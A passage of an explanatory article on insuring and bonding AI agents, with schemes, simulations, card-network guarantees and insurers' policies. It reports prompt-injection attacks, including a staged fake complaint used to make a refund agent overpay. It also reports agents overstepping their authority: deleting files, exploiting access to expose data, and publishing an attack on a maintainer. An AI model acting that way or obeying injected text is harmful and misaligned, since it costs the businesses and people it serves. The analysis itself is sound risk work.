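For other jobs, the agent needs the user's money to do the work, so a third party can't hold it until someone checks the result. For these jobs, the standard adds an underwriter, who assesses the risk, sets a premium and agrees to repay the user after a covered failure. The underwriter may also require the provider to pledge money as collateral, which the provider loses if the failure occurs.

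This cover is optional. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job ends unless a person explicitly accepts the whole risk. Protocols such as AP2 can show that the user authorised a payment, and the standard determines who gets which money if the job goes wrong.

The retailer's refunds belong in the second group because the agent pays customers from the retailer's account, and nobody knows until afterwards whether a payment was right.

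### A $10 currency exchange

Hua and colleagues illustrate the process with a user called Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars by a deadline. His software assistant offers a provider's agent a fee of $0.50. The provider asks for $2, the assistant accepts, and both sign an agreement. Every later message carries a hash of that agreement, so neither side can change the terms partway through.

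The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow. The provider then asks an underwriter to cover the $10, and the underwriter agrees in return for a $0.20 premium and $1 in collateral. Andy approves the premium himself, and the provider posts the collateral. The $10 can leave Andy's account once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have signed.

The provider changes the money through a bank and submits the receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange meets the terms, the provider collects its fee and gets its collateral back. Andy has paid $2.20 to change $10, but these amounts are unrealistic and only illustrate the steps.

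Suppose instead that the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers. Andy gets the $2 fee back and files a claim with the evidence. If the collateral goes towards his loss, as it does in the researchers' simulation, he receives the provider's $1 and another $9 from the underwriter. He ends up $0.20 worse off. The provider loses $1, and the underwriter, which keeps the premium, loses $8.80.

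Andy pays the premium before the provider decides whether to post collateral. If the provider refuses, Andy can go ahead without cover, but the standard has no rule for returning his premium. It mentions refunds only for cancelled jobs and leaves those to the agreement. The agreement should therefore also include a refund for cover that never took effect.

The standard also doesn't specify who the evaluator is or how that person or program decides. An evaluator can settle most questions about a currency exchange with a bank receipt, but equivalent evidence would be harder to find for a refund on a lamp that the customer says arrived broken.

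### How collateral sets the premium

Let M be the money at risk, p the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, σ the share of M that the provider posts as collateral, and λ the loading. The collateral D and the premium are then

D = σM

premium = p(1 − σ)M(1 + λ)

The collateral covers losses first, so the underwriter can lose only (1 − σ)M. Multiplying that by p gives the expected loss, and multiplying again by (1 + λ) adds the loading.

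For a $100 job with p = 0.15, σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the provider posts $50. The underwriter's expected loss is 15% of the other $50, or $7.50, and the 20% loading brings the premium to $9.

The collateral share rises with the estimated risk along an S-shaped curve:

σ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(p − m)))

Here m is the failure probability at which the provider posts half the money, and s sets how sharply the share rises around that point. The table shows a $100 job with a loading of 20%, m = 0.15 and s = 20. The researchers tried these values of m and s, among others.

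| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral from the provider | Premium from the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11.92 | $5.28 |
| 15% | $50.00 | $9.00 |
| 30% | $95.26 | $1.71 |

The user pays least for cover on the riskiest provider, because that provider bears almost all the loss itself. This makes sense as long as the provider can find the money. With 20 such jobs open at once, the provider would have about $1,900 tied up.

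The curve doesn't work well at every setting. Hua and colleagues want safe providers to post almost nothing, but with s = 5, another value they tried, a provider with no estimated risk would still post $32 on every $100.

The premium depends on the failure rate, p, and Hua and colleagues call risk modelling the bottleneck in their scheme. After 50 refunds without a failure, the refund agent's failure rate could still be 0.1% or 5.8%. Without collateral or loading, the fair premium on $100 would be $0.10 or $5.80, respectively. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using agents' traces for underwriting, which could give a better estimate of p if the traces resemble the insured work.

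### The 5,000-job simulation

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme on 5,000 simulated jobs. The typical job put about $55 at risk, though a few put much more at risk, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Each user estimated a provider's reliability from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought cover if it seemed worth the price. Providers posted collateral 90% of the time when the requirement was negligible and 10% of the time when it equalled the job's full value. When a provider refused, half the users went ahead without cover and the others cancelled.

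In the main test, the underwriter knew the true chance of failure for every job. As the loading rose from 0 to 1, taking the price of cover from the fair price to twice that, the share of jobs with cover fell from 44.6% to 12.6%. With fewer buyers, cover reduced users' average loss by 24%, down from 61%.

These inputs were chosen to stress the mechanism and aren't calibrated to real agents. For example, nobody would let a refund agent with a 15% failure rate run unattended. The direction of the result is believable, but the percentages don't predict what would happen in a market.

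The loss figures also omit the premiums that users paid. On the $100 job above, a user without cover loses $15 on average. The simulation counts a covered user's loss as zero, a 100% reduction, but that user has paid a $9 premium. Cover therefore saves the user $6 on average, all of which comes from the provider's collateral. A provider that forfeits an average of $7.50 on such jobs would probably raise its fee to recover the money.

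Collateral also prevented some failures, between 12% and 23% in this test, partly by stopping jobs altogether. If providers must post half the value of each of 100 jobs, then under the simulation's assumptions 50 post it, 50 refuse, and 25 of the jobs never happen. At a 15% failure rate, those 25 cancellations would prevent about four failures and 21 successes, but the reported benefit includes only the failures.

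#### Do fair premiums bankrupt the underwriter?

With no loading, the underwriter finished with a balance of −$1,412. Hua and colleagues conclude that a fair premium can't cover large losses and that the underwriter needs a positive loading to survive.

The result doesn't show this. On each covered job, the underwriter collected p(1 − σ)M and had a chance p of paying out (1 − σ)M. Because it knew p exactly, its expected profit was zero. Luck alone would produce a final balance somewhat above or below zero.

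About 2,230 of the 5,000 jobs had cover. If collateral paid for half of each, a rough calculation suggests that the final balance would vary by chance with a standard deviation of around $1,850, and that about one simulation in five would end at −$1,412 or worse. The same figure appears in two of the researchers' experiments, but both used the same settings, so the second does not confirm the first.

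In the next test, raising the loading to 10% improved the underwriter's balance by $4,831, to $3,419. On the same assumption about collateral, a 10% loading would have added less than $2,000, so the underwriter also seems to have been lucky.

A real underwriter does need a loading, because it has to pay staff and survive a run of losses on limited capital, even if its prices are right on average. But estimating how much loading is enough would take many repetitions of the simulation with those costs included.

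Misjudging risk did far more damage. When the underwriter failed to recognise any risk, it estimated p as zero and gave cover away for free. The share of jobs with cover rose to 82%, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt. Because the simulation let a bankrupt underwriter keep paying claims, users appeared to be best protected when it missed risks, with losses down by as much as 91%. Real users couldn't count on a bankrupt underwriter to pay.

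### Promises backed by the provider's deposit

Verifiable agent insurance, a design from Cheng Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids the pricing problem by leaving out the underwriter. A provider makes promises that a program can check and deposits money to back them. Nobody pays a premium or pools risk across providers, so the design is closer to a self-funded guarantee than to insurance.

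Suppose the vendor of a refund agent promises that the agent will never refund more than the customer paid. The vendor sets a payout of $500 and deposits a reserve of $5,000 (both figures are invented). A contract on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can change unnoticed, holds the money and a hash of the rule, so the vendor can't weaken the rule later without registering a new promise.

When the retailer finds an excessive refund, it files a claim and posts a bond. The contract sets $500 aside from the reserve. The vendor has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, who checks it against the hashes saved during the session and then runs the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the retailer gets the $500 and its bond back. Otherwise the $500 goes back to the reserve and the vendor keeps the bond.

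The retailer also wins if the vendor sends no trace, or sends one that doesn't match the hashes. *CrudiTEE* (2024), a design for cryptocurrency wallets, similarly compensates a user automatically if the service can't produce a signed message showing that the user authorised a transaction. Both designs count missing records against the provider, because otherwise a provider could defeat any claim by losing the evidence.

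A dishonest vendor might delete an action before the contract receives any hash of it. The harness guards against this by sending the user signed hashes, including one before each tool call. The call doesn't run until the user's software has stored the hash. Hua and colleagues tested this protection on a live network. A deleted action went undetected and the claim failed when the user had kept no signed hash. When the user had kept one, the trace no longer matched it and the claim succeeded.

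Those were two of 16 trial claims, and the other 14 also settled as the researchers intended. Filing a claim cost about half a cent in network fees, and the verdict cost about a fifth of a cent. The payouts were worth far less than a cent, so the trial shows that the software works but not how people would behave with real money at stake.

The fixed payout is the weakest part of the design. The retailer would get $500 whether the agent overpaid by $5 or by $2,000. The contract also pays out on each promise only once per session, so an agent that broke a promise 143 times in a session would owe no more than one that broke it once. Hua and colleagues criticise existing contracts because compensation may not match the loss, but their own design has the same fault.

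### How many violations a trace reveals

A verifier can only check what the trace contains. Hua and colleagues tested how often that is enough by applying their promises to agents' runs on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, which exposes agents to prompt injections; τ³-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop; and ClawsBench, which sets office tasks. They also altered τ³-bench and ClawsBench so that the harness recorded more, such as a user's approval of the exact action.

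| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from the original records | Detected with better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not changed |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All three | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |
| Without AgentDojo | 282 | 52 (18.4%) | 167 (59.2%) |

The headline rates of 63.6% and 79.8% depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplies 60% of the violating runs. Its attacks have specific targets, such as an account to send money to, so a list of permitted recipients is well suited to catching them. Without AgentDojo, the original records reveal fewer than one in five violations.

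Hua and colleagues describe the AgentDojo promises in two ways. In the main text, one promise forbids the specific phishing link used in an attack, which the provider of a real agent wouldn't know in advance. In the appendix, they describe 19 lists of permitted destinations based on the data before the attack. The lists are the fairer test, and the results probably reflect them, but the benchmark still favours this kind of rule.

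τ³-bench is closer to the refund agent's work. Its agents have to get a customer's confirmation before changing an order, and in the original version that confirmation is buried in the conversation. A program can't reliably tell whether "fine, go ahead" covers this particular change. Once the harness recorded each approval as a separate item, detection more than tripled. A vendor could make the same change without adopting any of the insurance design.

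The ClawsBench figures are weak evidence, because there were only eight violating runs. The violation labels are also doubtful. Three language models assigned them, and when people checked 30 of the runs, they found five violations, while the models had found one.

#### False alarms with money attached

The system also reported violations in 20 of 298 clean runs with the original records (6.7%) and in 22 with the better records (7.4%). In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The promise allowed emails only to addresses on a stored list, so the email broke it.

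Runs with violations outnumbered clean runs in the benchmark but wouldn't in an ordinary service, so even rates that look this low could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions contain a violation. At the rates for the better records, the system would find about eight of the violations and raise about 73 false alarms. If users filed a claim after every alarm, roughly nine payouts in ten would go to people whose agent had done nothing wrong.

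The provider can reduce this by testing each promise on past traces before putting money behind it. Most of the false alarms arose because the user had given permission in ordinary language, which the rule couldn't take into account. The rest came from ambiguous policies. In one ClawsBench run, an agent reread a document several times while editing it and broke a rule against repeated requests, which was meant to catch agents stuck in a loop.

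### Repairing the damage first

If a deleted database can be restored, paying the owner is a poor substitute for restoring it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) requires the provider to attempt a repair before anyone calculates compensation. The provider's deposit, or bond, then pays for the remaining harm, up to a limit.

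For each type of action, the provider registers in advance what the agent may touch, how to restore it, what evidence to keep and how to calculate the payout. In one example, an agent deletes too many rows from a database. The harness records the deletion, a recovery program restores a saved copy, and a second record shows which rows are still missing and how long the database was down. A formula turns those figures into a payment of up to $1,000.

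This would have suited the Replit deletion if a usable copy of the database existed. It wouldn't help with the refund agent's usual mistake. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers, data leaks and damage to reputation because nobody can reliably repair such harm or limit it in advance. They want a person to approve those actions.

In a synthetic database test, the bonded scheme reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. In one set of results, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. The bond covered 1,198 units of the difference. The other 1,332 units, more than half of the reduction, never occurred because the scheme let the agent carry out fewer of the harmful actions.

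Bindschaedler and colleagues run their scheme on a blockchain, but the loss was exactly the same when an ordinary company held the same bond under the same payout rules. The blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust any one company to hold the money, accept disputes and pay. A retailer and a vendor with a long relationship might well be happy to use a bank instead.

Claims go through without a full review unless somebody challenges them in time. A challenger puts up money and collects the claimant's bond if the challenge succeeds. If each side stakes $10 and checking the evidence costs $5, challenging is worthwhile only if the challenger has more than a 75% chance of winning, so many small false claims would go unchallenged. In a test with inflated claims and no challengers, the loss was about five times the normal level.

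In *Insured Agents*, Hu (2025) assigns checking to insurers that are themselves AI agents. Each insurer puts up money on behalf of a working agent in return for premiums, and gets private access to that agent's records through secure hardware to assess claims. Insurers compete for business, and Hu expects their prices to determine how much money should back each agent.

Competition gives an insurer a reason to examine the agent it covers, which a self-funded guarantee lacks. But it also gives the insurer a reason to undercharge to win business. In the Agentic Risk Standard's simulation, the underwriter that underestimated risk most had the most customers and the largest debts. If the insurer agents ran on the same underlying model, they might also all make the same mistake.

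### Staged failures and empty reserves

A promise to pay for failures gives whoever would be paid a reason to cause them. With verifiable agent insurance, the retailer could write a fake complaint containing a prompt injection, wait for the agent to overpay and collect $500 from the vendor. Cheng Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should follow its policy whatever a user writes.

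The claimant's bond doesn't prevent this attack, because the retailer would post it only after seeing the agent break the promise, when the claim was nearly certain to succeed. An attack that worked in one session out of 100 would earn an average of $5 a session, and the only cost of a failed attempt would be running it. Reducing the payout, or capping it at the actual loss, would make the attack less attractive.

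The Agentic Risk Standard pays only the actual loss, but this doesn't prevent all fraud. Suppose Andy secretly controls the provider in the currency exchange. He could have its agent send the $10 to another of his accounts and then report the payment as a failure. The $1 of collateral he forfeits as the provider would come back to him as the customer, and the underwriter would pay him another $9. After the $0.20 premium, his profit would be $8.80. Wenyue Hua and colleagues list such strategic behaviour among the problems for future research.

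A provider can also drain its own reserve. If the vendor of the refund agent knew a reliable way to make the agent break a promise, it could reclaim the entire $5,000 in ten sessions of its own, leaving nothing for real customers. Cheng Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and note that anyone could see the empty reserve, so the vendor could do it only once before losing its reputation. That risk would do little to deter a vendor that was about to close.

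Honest failures can empty the reserve just as fast. Ten payouts of $500 would exhaust it, and one bad update could cause far more than ten failures in a day. Later claimants would queue and be paid only if someone added money. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a bond worth ten maximum payouts fully covered bursts of eight failures but fell short when 16 arrived together.

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) describes a scheme for insuring users of a blockchain against attacks by the people who run it. The scheme destroys part of any forfeited deposit, so an attacker who also holds the insurance can't recover the full amount. Users also reserve their share of the cover in advance, and nobody else can claim it.

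Either idea could work for agents, though each has a drawback. If the contract destroyed $100 for every $500 it paid out, a vendor that drained its own reserve would lose a sixth of it. But honest vendors would have to deposit 20% more to offer the same protection.

Reserving a payout for every session would guarantee that no customer found the fund empty, but it would require far more money because users can file claims for up to 30 days after a session ends. If each refund were its own session, a vendor handling 1,000 refunds a week would have about 4,300 sessions open to claims at any time. Reserving $500 for each would take more than $2.1 million, to protect refunds averaging $50.

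### Promises that need judgement

Verifiable agent insurance excludes promises that depend on a judgement, such as whether a customer's lamp arrived broken, and better records would let it cover only some of them. In 81 of the τ³-bench runs whose violations the system still missed, checking for the violation means interpreting the conversation to determine whether what the agent told the customer had come from the customer or from its tools.

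Some actions are harder to check than they sound. Cheng Hua and colleagues examined nine real incidents, including one in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's files with a mistaken command. A promise could require the user to approve the exact command. But the trace would contain only the command's text, which doesn't show which files it will delete. The user could therefore approve it without realising the danger and have no claim.

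They found promises that might have applied to eight of the nine incidents if the harness had recorded the right details. In the ninth, an agent published a critical article about a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The trace could show what the agent published, but someone would have to decide whether the article was defamatory.

The other schemes leave such questions to a person or panel. Bindschaedler and colleagues use arbitration for disputes that their formula can't resolve, if the contract covers that kind of harm. In their tests, every type of disputed claim went where they intended, but they had written both the routing rules and the expected answers. They didn't test whether arbitrators would decide the cases well.

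Arbitration also brings back the slow human review that these designs are meant to avoid. An outside arbitrator could easily cost more than a disputed $50 refund. The retailer would do better to have an employee check the photograph for $1 before the agent pays, and to ask the vendor for promises only about amounts, recipients and approvals.

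## Cover from card networks and insurers

Escrow and provider deposits need a new agreement for each job or each agent. Card networks and insurers work on a larger scale, since they already pay for losses across millions of purchases and thousands of businesses. Some now sell cover for mistakes by AI agents, or plan to.

### American Express's guarantee for shopping agents

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, a promise to cardholders whose AI agents buy the wrong thing. The company would pay for the error itself, and the published terms mention no premium. They appear in a footnote to American Express' *The next generation of commerce* and set five conditions:

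- The customer paid with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of instructions that the customer approved.
- The purchase departs from that record.
- The customer has started a return with the shop, where possible.

A successful claim would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. American Express may refuse a fraudulent claim, or one that depends on a subjective instruction such as "best" or "really nice". It can change the terms at any time.

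Suppose a customer approves a white lamp for up to $100, and the agent buys a black one for $90. The customer has to try to return it before claiming from American Express. If the shop refunds the $90 but the customer paid $12 in postage, American Express might still owe the $12. A customer who asked for "a really nice lamp" and hated the one the agent bought would probably get nothing. Verifiable agent insurance likewise excludes promises that depend on judgement.

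The record comes from Intent Intelligence. American Express published the system's design on October 13, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The system captures the customer's instructions, and the customer approves them. It then issues a token, which the agent exchanges for a payment credential to use instead of the card number. etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that customers can set a maximum price, an expiry date and preferred shops. They can also make one purchase depend on another, for example by allowing travel insurance only once the agent has booked the flights.

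An automatic check would block some mistaken purchases before they led to a claim. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) gives an American Express executive's example, in which a customer asks for white Nike shoes, the agent sends the order to Adidas, and the system blocks it. The guarantee is therefore mainly useful for errors that the check misses. The check might miss an order for the wrong colour from the right shop, since American Express listed its specification for sharing shopping cart contents as unfinished.

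The record can also be wrong. If the agent wrote down size 6 instead of size 9 and the customer approved it without looking, a size 6 purchase would match the record. The published terms leave open whether that counts as an agent error.

In the April announcement, American Express said it wanted to authenticate the agent as well as the person. Registration would let the company do this, and also let it stop admitting an agent that kept making mistakes.

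If an attacker takes over the agent, American Express would treat the purchase as fraud, according to *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026). If the agent makes a mistake without being attacked, American Express says it will protect the shop from a chargeback, in which the card company takes the payment back from the shop. American Express would then bear the loss unless it recovered the money from the agent's provider.

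As of October 2026, nobody could use the guarantee. American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations, which agents need in order to send the record that a claim requires. The company also said it had seen no rise in disputes linked to agents, so there is no experience yet to show what the guarantee will cost.

### The gap in older policies

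The guarantee covers only purchases, so the retailer would have to rely on its business insurance to cover its refund agent's mistakes. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies of this kind. The figure comes from a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells an alternative.

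Most cyber insurance policies are written around a specific security event, such as unauthorised access or an attack that takes down a server, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026). An agent can cause a loss without such an event, by using access that the business deliberately gave it.

Reuters describes an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's initial access may be authorised. The lack of unauthorised access is even clearer when a refund agent pays $2,000 instead of $20, because paying refunds is its job.

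Reuters found that most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, says its cyber policies still apply when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. But if an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event.

Other kinds of policy are narrowing faster. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. National Law Review reports "absolute" AI exclusions in some policies for company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans.

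The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion that would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. A claimant could trigger it with an unproven allegation, as the think tank CSIS points out in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS also cites a report in The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

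CSIS reproduces a grid from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy. The grid marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This makes the gap in cover look wider than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to pay. For the refund agent, though, the gap may well be real. CSIS says covering the loss of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most businesses don't carry.

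### Policies written for AI

Several companies sell cover that names AI explicitly. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) introduced AIUC as an insurer of agents when the company launched in July 2025. AIUC combines a standard for an agent's safeguards, an audit against that standard and cover for the remaining losses. The audit can inform the price of the cover. But AIUC also earns money by certifying agents, so its certificate is more credible if AIUC or the insurer behind it loses money when a certified agent fails.

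The table compares AIUC with other sellers. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes the checks that Armilla, a specialist insurer, carries out. IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes a policy from HSB, which the reinsurer Munich Re owns. Cowbell (2026) describes its policy for larger firms. CSIS puts the ceiling for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

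| Seller | What it covers | Published limit | Checks and exclusions | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Damage caused by agents | Within the specialist ceiling | Certifies agents | Launched in July 2025 |
| Armilla | AI failures such as false outputs or poor performance | Within the specialist ceiling | Tests the model and reviews risk management; declines medical diagnostics and mental health | On sale |
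| Munich Re | Similar failures, for makers and users of AI | Within the specialist ceiling | Evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it | On sale |
| HSB | Other people's claims for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury | Partner companies can approve up to $100,000 themselves | None announced | Offered through partners |
| Cowbell Prime One | AI incidents, within a wider cyber policy | $10 million | For firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | On sale since April 2026 |
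| Cowbell AI Liability | A business's own losses and other people's claims after an "AI Incident" | None announced | Reviews monitoring, autonomy and governance | Available from January 1, 2027 |

HSB's policy covers the three kinds of harm that the new exclusion removes from general liability coverage. It pays only for claims that other people make against the policyholder, so it wouldn't cover the refund agent's overpayments.

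Public accounts of these products describe tests, limits and hypothetical losses, but none reports an insurer paying a claim for an agent's mistake. Some insurers may have paid claims privately, but buyers have no published settlement showing how a seller handles a disputed loss.

Cowbell's new policy comes closest to what the retailer needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count as an AI Incident. These include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, producing inaccurate output or failing to operate within its controls. Manipulation by an attacker and model drift, a gradual change in how the model behaves, also count. The policy may then pay to investigate the incident, correct the output, replace lost funds, cover runaway AI usage bills and defend against claims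 by others.

*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's examples, in which an accounts agent misreads approval records. Without human sign-off, it pays some invoices twice and pays for cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the business can't recover all of its money.

The refund agent's most common mistake may not qualify as easily. According to Cowbell's summary, the cover for lost funds applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures. A prompt injection or a payment above the agent's cap would fit. Suppose, though, that the retailer lets the agent pay refunds under $100 without approval, and the agent misreads an order and pays $80 instead of $40. The inaccurate output is an AI Incident, but the loss might fit none of the three categories, because nobody manipulated the agent and the payment needed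 no approval.

A retailer that gave its agent more freedom could therefore have fewer covered losses, because fewer payments would count as unapproved. The full policy may be broader than the summary, so the retailer should ask about this example before buying. It should also ask for the deductible and the exclusions, which Cowbell hasn't announced.

Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, meaning through an insurer that the customer's state hasn't licensed. State regulators don't normally approve the wording or prices of such policies, and state guarantee funds generally don't pay if the insurer fails.

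### Pricing with few past claims

Insurers normally price cover from past claims. In experience rating, they adjust a customer's premium to reflect that customer's own record. A short record can mislead, so they average it with the record of similar customers:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience the customer has, and a larger k makes the insurer rely more on the group. Suppose similar agents get 1% of refunds wrong, the retailer's agent got 0.4% of its last 1,000 wrong, and k is 4,000. Then Z is 0.2, and the estimated error rate is 0.88%.

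Insurers have few agent claims from which to calculate the group rate, and a new model can make the customer's own record out of date. Rare losses are even harder to price this way. A business with a 5% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss has a 77% chance of going five years without one, compared with 95% for a business with a 1% yearly chance, so five years without a loss is only weak evidence that a business is the safer of the two.

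*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers can't wait for better claims data. The length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so the claims would always describe older systems. The paper proposes that insurers use test results instead. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) would make an agent's autonomy one of the main factors in the price of its insurance. The same model might be a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much larger one when it can make payments. Zhu adds that cyber insurers also relied on scenarios and exposure assessments before they had long claims records.

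Test results can help estimate how often an agent fails, but insurers also need to know how much a failure costs. CSIS says the same kind of AI failure has cost from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion, but its examples aren't really the same kind. Air Canada owed the smaller sum after its chatbot misled a passenger, and the larger is Anthropic's copyright settlement. Losses from a refund agent with a firm cap on each payment would vary much less.

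#### Carelessness and deductibles

Cover can make a business less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a retailer's agent gets one in 1,000 of its $2,000 refunds wrong, and a $1 check on each refund catches every error. Without insurance, each check saves the retailer $2 on average, so it is worth doing. With full cover, the insurer gets that saving and the retailer has no financial reason to check.

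A deductible leaves the retailer with part of the loss, but it may have to be large. If the retailer bore the first $200 of each wrong refund, a check would save it only 20 cents on average. The deductible would have to exceed $1,000, half the loss, for the check to save more than it cost. The insurer could instead require checks on large refunds and set a smaller deductible, but it would need a way to verify that staff made them.

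#### Riskier buyers

The businesses with the most dangerous agents have the most reason to buy cover, a problem called adverse selection. For example, an insurer might offer cover to 100 retailers, of which 50 lose an average of $500 a year each and 50 lose $1,500 each. If it can't tell them apart, it might charge everyone $1,000. If the safer retailers will pay no more than $800, they won't buy. The insurer then collects $50,000 from the other 50 and expects to pay out $75,000.

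The insurer would have to raise its price to at least $1,500, and the safer retailers would have no cover, although a $600 policy might have suited both sides. Armilla's tests and AIUC's audits could help insurers tell safer retailers from riskier ones, but most insurers know much less about their customers. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on AI use and can't always tell whether a customer uses it.

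### When many customers fail together

Pooling works when losses are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. It should expect ten losses a year, totaling $1 million. If the losses are independent, they will exceed $2 million in fewer than one year in 500.

If all 1,000 customers use the same model and fail together, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but losses are zero in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Signing up more customers who use that model would only increase the loss in the bad year.

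The premium would also have to be much higher. Assume the insurer charges each customer $1,000 for expected losses and raises the rest of the money it might need from investors, who want 8% a year for putting it at risk. If losses are independent, $1 million from investors is enough in nearly every year and adds $80 to each premium. If everyone fails together, the insurer needs $99 million from investors, which adds $7,920. Cover would cost about $8,900 instead of $1,080, before administrative costs, although each customer is no more likely to have a loss.

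Spreading customers across models limits the loss from any one failure. If customers were split evenly among three models that failed independently, one model's failure would cost about $33 million. Losses would be more frequent, however, because at least one model would fail in about 3% of years. Insurers can't spread the risk much further, because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Different models may also fail together because they depend on the same cloud service or are vulnerable to the same attack.

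Insurers can limit their exposure to shared losses by excluding them, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they exclude model provider failures for now. This would protect the insurer, but if a faulty model update causes errors in a whole day's refunds, the retailer could be left without cover and recover little from the provider, whose liability is capped.

### GovAI's eight-part proposal

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sets out what Trout and colleagues think insurers would need in order to cover agents widely. The research organisation GovAI publishes the proposal on its website, but only one of the 37 authors works there. The lead author and three others work for AIUC. The table summarises the proposal's eight parts.

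| Part | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers share records of failures, and governments require disclosure of severe ones |
| Catastrophe modelling | Researchers estimate how many policies a single fault could affect |
| Standards | Specialist bodies define safeguards and accredit auditors |
| Contract design | Insurers state which AI losses they cover and exclude those they can't yet insure |
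| Risk selection | Underwriters examine safeguards and test agents, including with simulated attacks |
| Pricing | Test scores, safeguards and usage data help determine premiums |
| Monitoring | Insurers repeat the tests while the policy runs and help customers fix weaknesses |
| Claims | Technical specialists contain incidents, and their findings improve later underwriting |

Many of these parts depend on one another. An insurer can't use test scores to set prices until it knows which scores predict losses, and it needs incident data to find out. But businesses have little reason to share that data until doing so gets them better cover. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to build much of the system together. If they do, the researchers think insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030, many times the highest limit on specialist cover today. For the largest catastrophes,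 the researchers suggest other arrangements, including government backstops and a mutual fund among AI developers.

They also claim that agents are becoming harder to insure because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability and the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Their evidence on severity ranges from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

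That comparison is fairly weak. AI use grew enormously over the same period, and the worst incident among many users tends to be more severe than the worst among a few, even if each use is equally safe. Lawsuits are also only allegations, and at least one of the suits over a death concerns conversations with a chatbot, so it shows little about agents that make payments. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy has been improving. Newer models could well make cover easier to price for a refund agent with tight caps.

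Their point about concentration is stronger because it doesn't depend on a few prominent cases. As more businesses rely on the same models, insurers could face larger shared losses even if each agent makes fewer mistakes. Critics quoted by Rosanes note that AIUC stands to gain from the growth of specialist cover. That is a reason to check its forecasts, but it doesn't change how losses from a shared failure add up.

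### Insurers as safety regulators

CSIS and Trout et al. hope insurers will make AI safer by requiring precautions in return for cover. Fire insurers did something similar in the nineteenth century by founding organisations that wrote safety codes. Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because it also covers software that changes quickly, but its record is less encouraging.

CSIS says that cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice while legislation lagged behind. It also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let underwriters "discipline risk rather than merely price it". These accounts differ, but both could be partly true, because an insurer can use a questionnaire to persuade businesses to adopt a precaution without finding out whether they carry it out properly.

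If an insurer asked a retailer whether an employee approves every refund over $100 that its AI agent proposes, the retailer could truthfully say yes even if its staff approved them all without reading them. The insurer would learn more by asking what share of deliberately planted errors the staff catch.

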